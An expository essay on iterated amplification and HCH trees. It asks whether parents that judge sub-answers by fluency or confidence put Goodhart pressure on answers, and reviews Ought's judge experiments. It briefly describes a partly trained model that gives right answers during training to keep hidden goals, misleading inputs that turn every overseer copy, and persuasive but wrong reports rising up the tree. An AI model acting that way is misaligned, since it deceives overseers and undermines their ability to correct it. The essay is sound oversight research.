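# When parents in a question-answering tree judge sub-answers by their surface

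## Question-answering trees and how they are trained

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training a machine-learning model to answer questions that no person can answer, or even check, alone. A person splits the hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to give answers of that quality without the help, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for work such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network, where nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour for a model to copy or judge its performance well enough to reward it. Whoever combines the answers, a person at first and often a model later, can seldom check them in depth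 and may judge them by how confident, fluent, long or well laid out they are.

### One question, three children

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short public account of the method, uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person breaks the task into three parts: consider attacks on the servers, consider attacks on the routers, and consider how those attacks might interact. The one who asks is the parent, the three who answer are its children, and each child's answer is a sub-answer. Children can have children of their own. The child responsible for the routers might ask about each router in turn, and so on until the questions are ones a person can answer without help, such as whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

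Suppose the child with the routers reports, in two tidy paragraphs, that all forty are safe except one with outdated firmware. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, describes what the parent would see at this point. Its workspace holds the question, the sub-questions asked so far and the replies, but not the child's own workspace, which includes the sub-questions the child asked and any doubts it left out of its reply. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, the parent may also look at small parts of the underlying material, but never all of it. The parent could therefore open one router's configuration file, but it asked the child because it does not have time to go through all forty.

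The sub-question about interactions makes the problem worse because the parent has to include the two earlier sub-answers in it. A mistake about the routers then becomes a premise for another child.

Some sub-answers are easy to check. Ought uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?", with 300 × 5019 as one of the sub-questions. A parent who gets back 1,505,700 can quickly compare it with 300 × 5000, which is 1.5 million. The parent has no such quick check for "the routers are safe", and may instead judge it by surface features, which are properties visible without checking the content.

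### The ideal tree

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's name for the same tree with a copy of one human at every node and no models. Its definition is circular, like its name. A human has a question-answering machine that answers any question exactly as she would answer it with the same machine at hand. She is then consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, without end. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as in effect a massive tree of humans consulting each other. Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a standard that a trained system might approximate.

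Because the definition is circular, a human who passes every question on unchanged produces an endless chain in which no one does any work. The definition fixes a single answer only if the questions get smaller at each level. Ought deals with this by giving each node fifteen minutes and a budget of calls, and the node gives part of that budget to each child. HCH is the limiting case in which the budget is unlimited.

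In a plain tree, parents and children exchange only text questions and answers. This is a severe limit, since a parent that had to sort a million items could not even take in the list. Ought therefore considers several additions. A pointer is a reference to a piece of data that a node can open or pass along unopened. Pointers to other nodes let a parent send a follow-up question to a child that has already replied. Workspaces can persist after the reply, so that someone can correct them later and the correction reaches the parent. A further command would let a node inspect the whole tree of workspaces. Variants in which the nodes talk to each other directly and share a memory are called "strong HCH", although some writers call these "HCH" too.

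These additions affect how much a parent depends on surfaces. In a plain tree, the parent has only the sub-answer. With pointers, the child can attach the log entries behind each claim, and the parent can open one or ask another child to do it. A drawback of shared memory is that a node can affect others without going through its parent. Ought prefers data that nobody can overwrite, partly because it keeps the instruction to every node simple: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you."

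### One round of training

A real system replaces the human copies with a model. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a round starts with a question Q. The human, H, writes a sub-question Q1, and the current model, X, returns an answer A1. H reads A1 and writes Q2. After a fixed number k of sub-questions, H writes a final answer A. This process is called amplification, and H together with the copies of X makes up the amplified system, Amp(X).

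The next step is distillation, in which X trains on the pair (Q, A) so that it learns to produce something like A by itself, without the amplified system. There is no answer key to check A against. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes A as an approximation of the correct answer, which the next, more powerful system treats as its target.

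At the start X answers at random, and H can only handle questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the simple parts of slightly harder questions to X, X learns the slightly harder answers, and so on. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model on the record of H's decisions, and this model takes over as parent in producing the training data. (Their experiments were on toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded program in the role of H.)

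Training affects the sub-answers A1 to Ak even though they are not part of the training pair, because the same X answers questions at every level. The designer has to choose a range of training questions broad enough to include the sub-questions, so the router question also appears as a Q in its own right, with its own parent. X will tend to give that parent's answer about routers as a sub-answer in the next round.

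The finished model does not contain the tree. Each round performs a single split, and X may reach the answer in a quite different way. If all goes well, X approximates a very large team of copies of H. With three sub-questions per node, a tree that extends ten layers below the root has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 nodes in its bottom layer.

### Two targets for distillation

The distillation step can train X in two ways. Imitation training teaches X to give the answer that Amp(X) would give, while approval training teaches it to give the answer that Amp(X) would rate highest. Hubinger calls these schemes imitative amplification and approval-based amplification.

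Take the router question again. Under imitation training, the parent consults its children and writes an answer, and the update raises the probability that X produces that text. Nobody grades an attempt by X. Under approval training X does make an attempt, and the amplified system then has to answer a new question: how good is this answer? William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, writes the update as

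score(a) × ∇ log p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that X gives answer a. Each sampled answer gets a push in proportion to its score, so over many samples probability moves from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones. Say that X sometimes gives a short answer that names the faulty router and admits to not having checked the passwords, and sometimes a long one, with headings, that declares all forty secure. If the parent scores these 6 and 8, X drifts toward the long one, whether or not it is true.

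Everitt and colleagues distinguish training labels that a system's answer can affect from those it cannot. In their example of the first kind, a widely trusted forecast of a share price may move the price later used to score it. A parent's rating is also of the first kind, because it depends on the answer. An imitation target does not depend on any attempt by X at the question, although X, acting as a child, supplied the sub-answers used to produce it.

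Hubinger also argues that the two schemes have different limits given unlimited data, model size and training time. Imitation leads to HCH, while approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models. Each model in this tree maximizes the approval of a human who consults an earlier model, which maximized someone else's approval. But he says approval may also lead to HCH if the human rates an answer by its distance from what she would have said before seeing it.

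William_S argued that the two kinds of training converge. The human whom X imitates might search through every possible answer for the one with the highest rating. X would then learn to imitate the result of that search, and with unlimited computation both kinds of training would produce the same top-rated answer. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected in the comments that this did not sound like imitation. Shah described plain imitation as running the amplified system on many questions and training on whatever it answers. Shah's use of the term is better, but the worry remains, because imitation training does not prevent a parent from searching for the answer it would rate highest.

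Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but suspected that many important applications would use approval training, in which they would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximize it.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary economics in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin's reformulation and to Marilyn Strathern, who made it widely known. For a parent in a tree, the measure is how good a sub-answer looks, and the goal is for it to be right. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure M can diverge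 from a goal G.

In the regressional kind, M is G plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high M also selects for noise. If a parent collects ten honest reports on the routers and keeps the one that reads best, that report will be partly better informed and partly just better phrased. If quality and phrasing are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a report that looks two points better than average is, on average, one point better in quality. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post where Garrabrant introduced the four kinds, describes this one as the most benign and the hardest to avoid. The parent should still take the best-looking report, but expect it to be less good than it looks.

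Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes M beyond the range where its relation to G has been observed. Among ordinary sub-answers, those that cite more log entries may well be better, but one that cites four hundred may come from a child that pasted in everything it found. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart with the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

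Causal Goodhart occurs when someone produces a sign of quality without producing the quality that normally causes it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality. A parent that therefore tells its children to write at length gets longer answers with no more information. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version of this in which a model that scores answers has learned to use length as a feature, and selecting by its scores yields longer answers that are no better. That case is hard to distinguish from regressional Goodhart. Garrabrant's test is that causal Goodhart goes away if one only samples cases where the metric M is already high, without doing anything to raise it.

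The adversarial kind requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, a child that wants the company to buy a particular firewall, and knows that the parent trusts exact figures, puts an exact figure next to its recommendation. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cobra effects in this category, named after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras because British authorities paid for dead ones. In these cases the agent need not start out hostile, because the incentive makes the measure part of the agent's goal. Approval training works this way because X learns to raise the parent's rating.

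*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, under which optimizing a measure too far is useless, from a strong version, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. In a question-answering tree, selecting ever harder for sub-answers that look good may do little damage if no sub-answer can look much better than it is. But if a few look enormously better than they are, hard selection will pick those few.

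*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional one does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for trees, because the ten children in the regressional example above write what they would have written anyway.

### Reliance and pressure

That points to a distinction between reliance and pressure, which applies to all four kinds. Reliance is a parent's habit of treating surface features as evidence that a sub-answer is right, and it does harm when those features mislead. Pressure is a process in which a parent's preference for certain features makes answers more likely to have them.

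Suppose that ten of every hundred sub-answers about routers are wrong but confidently worded, and that the parent accepts anything confidently worded. Ten errors get through. If the parent's judgments don't affect the children, about ten will get through in the next hundred as well. But if the parent's ratings are used to train the model, every confident answer earns a high rating, including the ten wrong ones. The next version of X will then sound confident more often, even when it is wrong, and the parent will still accept those answers.

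Parents can rely on the surface of sub-answers even when there is no pressure to make those answers more polished. Ought observes that in a tree of human workers, a wrong reply from the middle of the tree can spoil the overall answer if the workers who use it are not careful enough. As long as nobody trains or selects the workers by how well their replies were received, later replies will not become more polished as a result.

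Pressure can also easily arise without reliance. A parent might check every sub-answer against the logs and still rate tidy ones higher because they take less time to read. This parent does not treat tidiness as evidence, but training on its ratings will make the answers tidier. Or a developer might train a model on the ratings of careless parents and then have it answer a careful one. The careful parent does not rely on surface features, but the earlier ratings have already shaped the answers it receives.

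Pressure can also come from best-of-n, in which a parent draws several answers to the same sub-question and keeps the one it scores highest. This changes which answers move up the tree but not how the model writes them.

Better checking reduces the harm from reliance in any tree, but removing pressure requires either cutting the link between the parent's preferences and the answers it will receive or changing those preferences. HCH has no training step, which is the main reason to think its parents can misjudge a sub-answer without making the next one more misleading.

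## Why the ideal tree puts no pressure on its answers, and where that claim weakens

A child in HCH answers as one particular human would. Suppose it returns two fluent but wrong paragraphs about the forty routers, and the parent believes them and passes the mistake up the tree. The child receives no score, and no update makes fluent paragraphs slightly more likely next time. A parent who asks about other equipment tomorrow consults the same human, whose writing is no better or worse than before.

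A node's answer is h(q, a₁, …, aₖ), where q is its question, a₁ to aₖ are the sub-answers it received, and h is the human's way of answering. A parent's misplaced trust in fluency is part of h. It affects what she writes but not which h the other nodes use, because the definition of HCH fixes h in advance. Approval training, by contrast, replaces h with a model, and the parent's ratings help set the model's parameters. Fluency may be a poor guide to truth in HCH, but a parent's trust in it does not make it a worse one, so this is not yet a Goodhart effect as Manheim and Garrabrant use the term.

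### Hubinger's argument from the optimum

In 2020 Hubinger made a related case about loss functions, the quantities that training is meant to minimize. He calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest loss any model can reach is at least trying to do what its designers want.

In imitation training, a model that answers as HCH would achieves the lowest possible loss. Designers therefore know what they are aiming at, and since HCH consists only of humans, they can ask what those humans would do. Hubinger sees no comparable endpoint for approval training.

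Hubinger's definition uses the word "trying", and a commenter asked why an optimal model should not also have to succeed. Hubinger replied that HCH can fail innocently and still count as aligned. A parent that believes a wrong sub-answer because it is fluent fails innocently in this sense, so his claim is compatible with an HCH that is often wrong about routers.

Hubinger also considers the four kinds of Goodhart failure. He thinks a loss function that is outer aligned at optimum almost entirely rules out the causal and extremal kinds, because low loss goes with alignment for a known reason and still does at the extreme. The regressional and adversarial kinds cannot occur at the optimum, but they can occur before training reaches it. A partly trained model may have learned a proxy for its target, such as "write what a careful report looks like", that scores almost as well. Or it may have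 goals of its own and give the right answers during training so that training does not change them.

Real training always stops before reaching the optimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee that a trained system deviates from its objective, however well the designers chose it. Hubinger does not claim otherwise. For the optimum to be exactly HCH, the designers would also have to keep enlarging the set of training questions. He values the property because a loss function that works only at today's level of ability may stop working when a stronger model optimizes it harder, and he thinks this is much less likely if the optimum is safe.

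Much then depends on how the humans in HCH behave. One commenter pointed out that human society is also just a lot of humans, yet often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. Hubinger thought an HCH of carefully instructed people was more likely to be too weak to be useful than to be misaligned.

### Searching for the best-rated answer

A human in HCH can ask one copy for an answer, ask another how good it is, repeat this a thousand times and keep the highest-rated answer. William_S points out that imitation allows this by default. The dispute over whether training on the result counts as "imitation" does not matter here, because the search would happen inside the ideal tree, where there is no training.

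Suppose one candidate answer in a thousand is wrong but looks better than any correct answer. A parent who takes the first reply gets such an answer 0.1% of the time. If she draws a hundred and keeps the best-looking one, she picks a wrong answer of this kind whenever the hundred include at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With a thousand candidates it is 63%, and with five thousand it is 99%.

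The search does not change what the copies tend to write, so the next search starts from the same one-in-a-thousand rate. Like any best-of-n selection, the search puts pressure on what reaches the top, but that pressure does not build up from one question to the next as it can in training.

The source of the candidates matters too. Ten drafts by honest copies are probably all reasonable attempts. William_S also considers a search over every possible answer of fewer than 100 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10¹⁴¹ of these. Nearly all are gibberish, but they include any answer of that length that could look right to this human for reasons unrelated to the routers, even if no honest copy would write it.

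Hubinger proposed instructing the humans not to use the tree in certain ways, such as to run arbitrary computer programs. William_S replied that a ban on searching arbitrary text for the most approved answer would be a similar rule, but he doubted that such rules would leave the system capable enough. Nobody has worked out what a safe limited search looks like, and he suggested that some problems, such as finding better ways to split up questions than humans already use, may have no solution without a search.

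Christiano has defended search on similar grounds. He argued that looking through many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good algorithm, and that a system that cannot use it will lose to systems that can. One reply was that a human inside the tree can at least search carefully. Because she knows the situation, she can decide how many candidates to test and avoid generating the kinds most likely to fool her, whereas a training algorithm follows whatever limits its designer set beforehand.

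William_S suggests two ways search might be made safe, but says neither has been worked out yet. The evaluator could reject many answers that are probably good to avoid accepting a bad one. Or it could examine each new candidate more thoroughly than the last. A fixed level of scrutiny doesn't limit the total risk of being fooled in this way, but if the chance started at one in a thousand and halved with each candidate, the total would stay below one in five hundred however long the search went on.

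In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) writes that a cautious human makes the system weaker but more likely to stay true to her interests. His intuition was that a system that predicts what the human would say probably cannot match the full ability of its predictor, while one that maximizes her evaluation probably can match the full ability of its learner. Anyone who wants more capability therefore has a reason to bring selection back, either inside the tree or in training.

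### More than one HCH

A different problem is that HCH is defined circularly, so more than one set of answers may fit the definition. Suppose a table T lists an answer to every question. For each question, the human looks up anything she likes in T and enters her own answer in a new table, F(T). HCH is a table for which F(T) = T, called a fixed point. If the human answers "Is router 12 safe?" by looking up the same question in T and copying the answer, "yes" and "no" both satisfy the definition.

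The commenter cousin_it raised a worse case in response to Christiano's post. There might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving it as her own answer. If the human consults the table on every question, a table with the universal answer in every row is also a fixed point. Every parent in such a tree would accept a sub-answer that has nothing to do with her question.

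In reply, paulfchristiano agreed that the human's behaviour does not determine a unique HCH unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of sub-questions ends. He wrote that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out. He would not count on a method to find the good one by itself.

Most of that work is making sure questions shrink. The human answers the easiest ones without looking at T, so those rows are the same in every fixed point. Rows that depend only on those rows are the same too, and so on up to any question with a finite tree below it. Vaniver, another commenter, suggested that each node also pass down the list of questions above it, so a copy can notice when it is going in a circle.

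So in a finite tree, the universal answer can appear only if some human writes it unprompted or finds it in the material she was given. A message that has to survive word for word is also fragile, because one copy of the human who paraphrases it stops it from being passed on. Patterns that the human recreates on her own are likely to last longer. For example, a parent who reads three alarmed sub-answers will probably write an alarmed answer, however the sub-answers are worded.

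### Inputs that mislead every copy

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano separates accidents from attacks. One copy might behave badly on one day in a million, and a large group can tolerate that because two copies seldom fail together. An attack is a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage, and ten copies who read the same messages will all fail. HCH has this weakness at every node. The same is true of milder cases, since a layout that makes this human less careful at one node will probably do so at others.

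*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes how one corrupted node could spread an attack to others. An overseer is the human who handles a question at a node, and the paper distinguishes two kinds. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much as she can of the question and of the replies to her sub-questions. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed set small enough for people to check for attacks, and she passes along anything longer without reading it.

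Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. Sets between those sizes include all phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or all coarse grey images of 6 to 24 pixels. One could in principle write down the human's response to every message in such a set and replace her with the resulting table, so a low-bandwidth overseer could not do any job that a table could not.

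The safe figure comes from an estimate of how many queries testers could check. Someone who writes a query every thirty seconds for forty hours a week writes about 200,000 in a year, and ten people write two million. Christiano suspects that testers who deliberately look for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. Their two million queries would then find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random ones.

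His plan is to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He measures the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a certain random procedure comes up with Q. Half the time, the procedure makes up a larger question and picks one of its N sub-questions. If the sub-question Q′ can arise from the larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, then

μ(Q′) > (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

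Q′ is therefore simpler than each of the larger questions as long as none of them accounts for more than 1/(2N) of that sum. "When did it happen?" could be a sub-question of many questions about causes and consequences, so it easily meets this condition. With N = 16 the limit is 1/32, which means that a sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity, and expected someone to find a better one.

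Short messages leave less room for surface features. A seven-word reply cannot have headings or polished paragraphs, but it can still include "definitely safe". However, short messages also prevent humans from using any skill that depends on seeing the whole input. In Christiano's example, the tree translates from French, but no node may read the entire sentence. Translation quality falls, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and have to recommend a dictionary. Hubinger doubts that low-bandwidth overseers can do very much and thinks HCH generally needs high-bandwidth ones. His argument about the optimum therefore concerns a tree whose humans are still exposed to long, persuasive text.

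Christiano also concedes in *Universality and security amplification* that even if every member behaves well, the group "is applying selection pressure to patterns and behaviors propagating through the group". Suppose that a copy far below the router question abandons its task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear about a dishonest supplier. Its parent finds this alarming and passes it on, as does the next parent up, while a dull but correct remark about router 12 goes no further. The alarming message reaches the top because parents preferred it, even though there was no training and everyone meant well.

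This is the closest plain HCH comes to putting pressure on its answers, and neither banning search nor shrinking questions removes it. Christiano thinks it can probably be solved by making groups harder to attack in the same way as individuals, but he says the tools for analysing it don't exist yet. One natural limit on the effect is that each new question to HCH starts a new tree with the same unchanged human, so messages that won in one tree have no advantage in the next.

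### Worley on selection by observation

Worley, a writer on AI alignment, doubts in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* that HCH escapes the problem. The argument starts from the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. Worley calls the combination of this with an imperfect measure Goodhart's curse, and identifies it with regressional Goodhart. According to Worley, a human in HCH prefers an AI that she believes, from observation, does what she wants, and with enough optimization, what she observes and what she wants will diverge. Worley allows that careful design might let HCH avoid the curse.

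This is an odd description of HCH, because nobody in the definition chooses between AIs. It fits developers trying to approximate HCH much better, if they train several models and keep the one whose answers seem most like HCH's. It also fits a parent who picks among several sub-answers.

One commenter accepted that the curse applies to HCH but pointed out that it also applies to buying apples at the grocery store. The commenter asked why the bias in HCH should be large enough to cause a catastrophe, as it might be for a superintelligent system that maximizes a slightly wrong estimate of what people want. Worley answered that in the limit of superintelligence HCH would apply so much pressure that any deviation would become a problem, and that AI would probably advance too quickly for people to notice and correct the deviation.

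Another commenter objected that the curse causes disappointment, which is different from harm. Someone who picks the best-looking option still does better on average than someone who picks at random. If the best option is better than the others by much more than the errors in the estimates, the curse hardly matters.

A calculation supports this second commenter if errors are normally distributed. If quality and phrasing in the earlier router reports each have a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking of ten reports looks about 2.2 points better than average and is about 1.1 points better in quality. The best-looking of a million looks about 6.9 points better and is about 3.4 points better in quality. The gain in quality has roughly tripled along with the disappointment. Long-tailed errors of the kind that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse could change this result.

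Worley is right that we can't assume that errors are well-behaved. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that, without a mathematical description of the gap between measure and goal, nobody can tell whether the gap is harmless or will make the measure fail under strong optimization. But the strength of the optimization depends on the tree. A parent who compares three replies is much closer to the apple buyer than to the superintelligent maximizer, while Worley's warning seems fair for a parent who searches a million candidates.

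### Habits the human brings with her

The human in HCH learned to write outside the tree, where teachers, editors and employers rewarded her for sounding sure of herself. Some of them, like the parents in the tree, could not check what she wrote. Her wrong answers will therefore have some polish from the start. She may also unintentionally leave out evidence against her conclusions, and if she does, every copy of her will do the same.

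The person HCH copies developed these habits under pressure before she was copied. Within HCH they are a starting bias, a share of misleading answers that stays the same however often parents believe them. Better instructions or copying someone else might reduce this bias. It is hard to say whether she would see through her own rhetoric more or less easily than a stranger would.

### When the claim holds

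HCH puts no pressure on its answers if the human stays the same whatever her parents think of her replies. If organisers replaced her with a better stylist because her replies read badly, they would be adding the feedback that HCH lacks. Questions also have to get smaller down the tree, or there may be no single HCH to make claims about. And she has to take sub-answers more or less as they come, without ranking a large number of them by how good they look.

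The hardest condition to meet is that parents must not choose which messages to pass on by how they sound. This is difficult to guarantee in a large tree of people who read long texts in a hurry. If parents do choose this way, the tree selects for persuasive messages within a single question, although it still does not teach the human to write them.

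## How a parent judges an answer it cannot check

Most research on how people and models judge answers uses a single judge rather than a tree. The judge sees one or two answers it cannot fully check, then picks one or gives a score. A parent is in much the same position, so these experiments are good evidence on whether parents judge sub-answers by their surface.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* (2019) explains why someone who delegates a hard question has trouble checking the answer. The outcome may take years to appear and may still be difficult to interpret. The person also can't check all of the expert's reasoning, because the expert has more knowledge, context or time, which is why she was asked. Ought's example is a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert answers that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another answers that the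 surgery will pay for itself over ten years. Someone with no medical training can judge these answers by little except how they sound.

The same person can check an answer to a much smaller question, such as which considerations come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts. If one expert lists appearance, cost and complications while another lists fraud and cancer, the person can settle the disagreement by reading the posts. Ought hoped to connect the big question to small ones like this through a series of questions in between.

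In the forty-router example, more time would let a parent open every file, and a pointer to the child's notes would let her see that the child skipped the passwords. But if she does not know what an unsafe setting looks like, she could read all forty files and still not know whether the routers are safe.

### Whether a tree can supply missing expertise

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that more copies of the same human cannot make up for missing expertise. He debated this with Joe Collman, who was more hopeful about HCH, in a discussion of why bureaucracies fail. Wentworth had worked in and around several bureaucracies and said most people in them meant well, so shared good intentions would not fix them. He thought the main trouble was that good ways of dividing up a problem are scarce, partly because judging whether specialised work was done well takes background knowledge.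 Government intelligence services, much like HCH, exist to support a decision-maker at the top, and in his experience such organisations are no less dysfunctional than others.

Collman replied that this mostly shows HCH would be inefficient, and that it wasn't designed to be efficient. It could spend more than 99% of its effort on robustness. As in science, many teams would try different approaches in parallel, criticise each other and fail more often than they succeeded.

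Wentworth replied that delegating this judgment leads to a regress. A parent who cannot tell real expertise from prestigious fakery could ask a child which of two experts to trust, but she would then have to decide whether the child is good at judging experts, and she probably lacks the knowledge for that too. Asking another child about the first raises the same problem again. Wentworth concluded that no amount of delegated thinking avoids it.

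Redundancy helps against slips, as it does against Christiano's accidents. If each of three copies independently overlooks an unsafe setting 10% of the time, a majority overlooks it only 2.8% of the time. But voting doesn't help if none of the copies has heard of the kind of attack the setting allows.

Collman proposed other defences besides votes. The human at the top could pass the unaltered question to a community of nodes, so that a bad first split would not ruin the whole answer. Nodes could ask about possible misunderstandings at every step, and a hand-picked team with carefully chosen tools could serve as the human. Wentworth objected that each defence assumes the humans will think of it. If the answer to every problem was that the humans could do something about it, he wanted a full list of those things in advance. Collman replied that the system includes a human because such a list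 is impossible to write. Wentworth was not satisfied, because people who do not know the right questions cannot notice that HCH is failing to ask them.

They also differed on what the argument applies to. Collman found it more plausible as an objection to trained systems, which might have to trade caution against training effort and could not support such elaborate structures, though he noted that distillation keeps the extra effort to a constant multiple of the human training time. When HCH could not solve a problem, he expected it to admit its limits more often than give a wrong answer. Wentworth thought the regress applied to HCH itself, since it depends only on what the human at the top can recognise.

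The regress holds if the parent can check nothing that bears on the expert's claim. She is better off if she can judge the answer to some smaller question that bears on it, as in the example of the Reddit posts. Neither man had evidence on how often such questions exist.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023) makes a similar argument about outsourcing in general. A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, replied that the argument proves far too much. He said people constantly hand over mental work they could not do themselves, because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. His example was Tim Cook, who could not design an iPhone alone. Wentworth thought that when outsourcing succeeds, it is usually because the client could have done the work, wants only to impress other non-experts, or is buying a standard product whose faults other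 experts would notice. He added that failure is the default rather than a certainty, and that mild failures are more common than total ones.

Another commenter pointed out that the Moon landing was hard to engineer but easy to verify. Wentworth's counterexample was his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a customer-tracking app that turned out slow and buggy. A third commenter observed that non-programmers can see that an app is slow. Wentworth agreed, but said that only a programmer can pick out a competent developer beforehand. The uncle discovered the app's problems by using it, but there is no similar way to test the answer "The routers are safe" until someone attacks them.

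### Judges who see only part of a text

In 2019, Ought tested whether asking smaller questions can make up for what a judge does not know. A judge had to choose between two answers about what a reviewer for the website Pitchfork thought of an album's music, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong but plausible answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question went to a new judge, who chose between the two experts' answers to it in the same way. This continued until a judge chose without asking anything. The experts could not lie about quotations or where they appeared in the review.

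The honest expert did not win reliably. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many of the strategies that emerged were too specific to the rules or to album reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, and one avoidable mistake could give the malicious expert a win, so Ought began looking into having several people answer the same question and vote. Trees also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision at the top.

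Some of the strategies were meant to work around the judge's lack of expertise. One was to split each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each. Another, from Christiano and Ought's William Saunders, was for the judge to always begin by asking the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the two answers. The malicious expert can suggest a procedure too, so a judge who doesn't know how to compare procedures faces Wentworth's regress again. Ought considered none of these strategies sufficient alone.

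Ought's next experiment, published in January 2020, dropped the questioning and had the experts write out each argument beforehand. As Ought describes it, an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim in either case, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined it. The judges had not read the review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations, and a judge rated one step of the argument without seeing the others. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

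| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy. At least four people rated each step, and Ought chose how to combine their ratings, and what counted as a pass, after seeing the data and separately for each depth. With two other settings, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59% and 55%. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text than those at depth 1. The experiment suggests that evidence helps, since judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, but it does not establish that a second layer adds anything.

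Because every step had to pass, the method also rejected most true claims. If judges pass each sound step 80% of the time, and their judgments are independent, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41% of the time. A parent that accepts a report only if every part seems convincing will accept few false reports, but it will also reject many good ones.

The judges tended to believe what they read. Average ratings were mostly above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false. In the setting with 59% accuracy, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, an expert claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it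 spread. But the reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic approach to history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because they could reply only with quotations.

A report on the routers that leaves out the passwords has the same kind of gap, even if each sentence in it is true and well supported.

### People who check a model that is usually right

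Judges in the album experiment knew that one of the two experts was trying to trick them. A parent will often deal with a model that is right most of the time, which calls for a different kind of caution. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw an answer by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and knew that the model was usually but not always correct. It was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about twenty minutes researching each question online, without AI tools. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to research its answer.

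The suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Anyone who had accepted every answer from the model without doing any research would have scored 75%.

Doing their own research even made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, although their confidence rose more when the model was right. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Domain experts later reviewed the model's suggestions for checking the answers it had got wrong, and judged that on average only 39% were likely to steer a layperson towards the right answer. A parent that prompts a child for ways to check the child's own report may get similarly poor advice, even if the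 child is not deceptive.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 other people chatted with an older model, GPT-3.5, before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both sides, a minimal form of debate, reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

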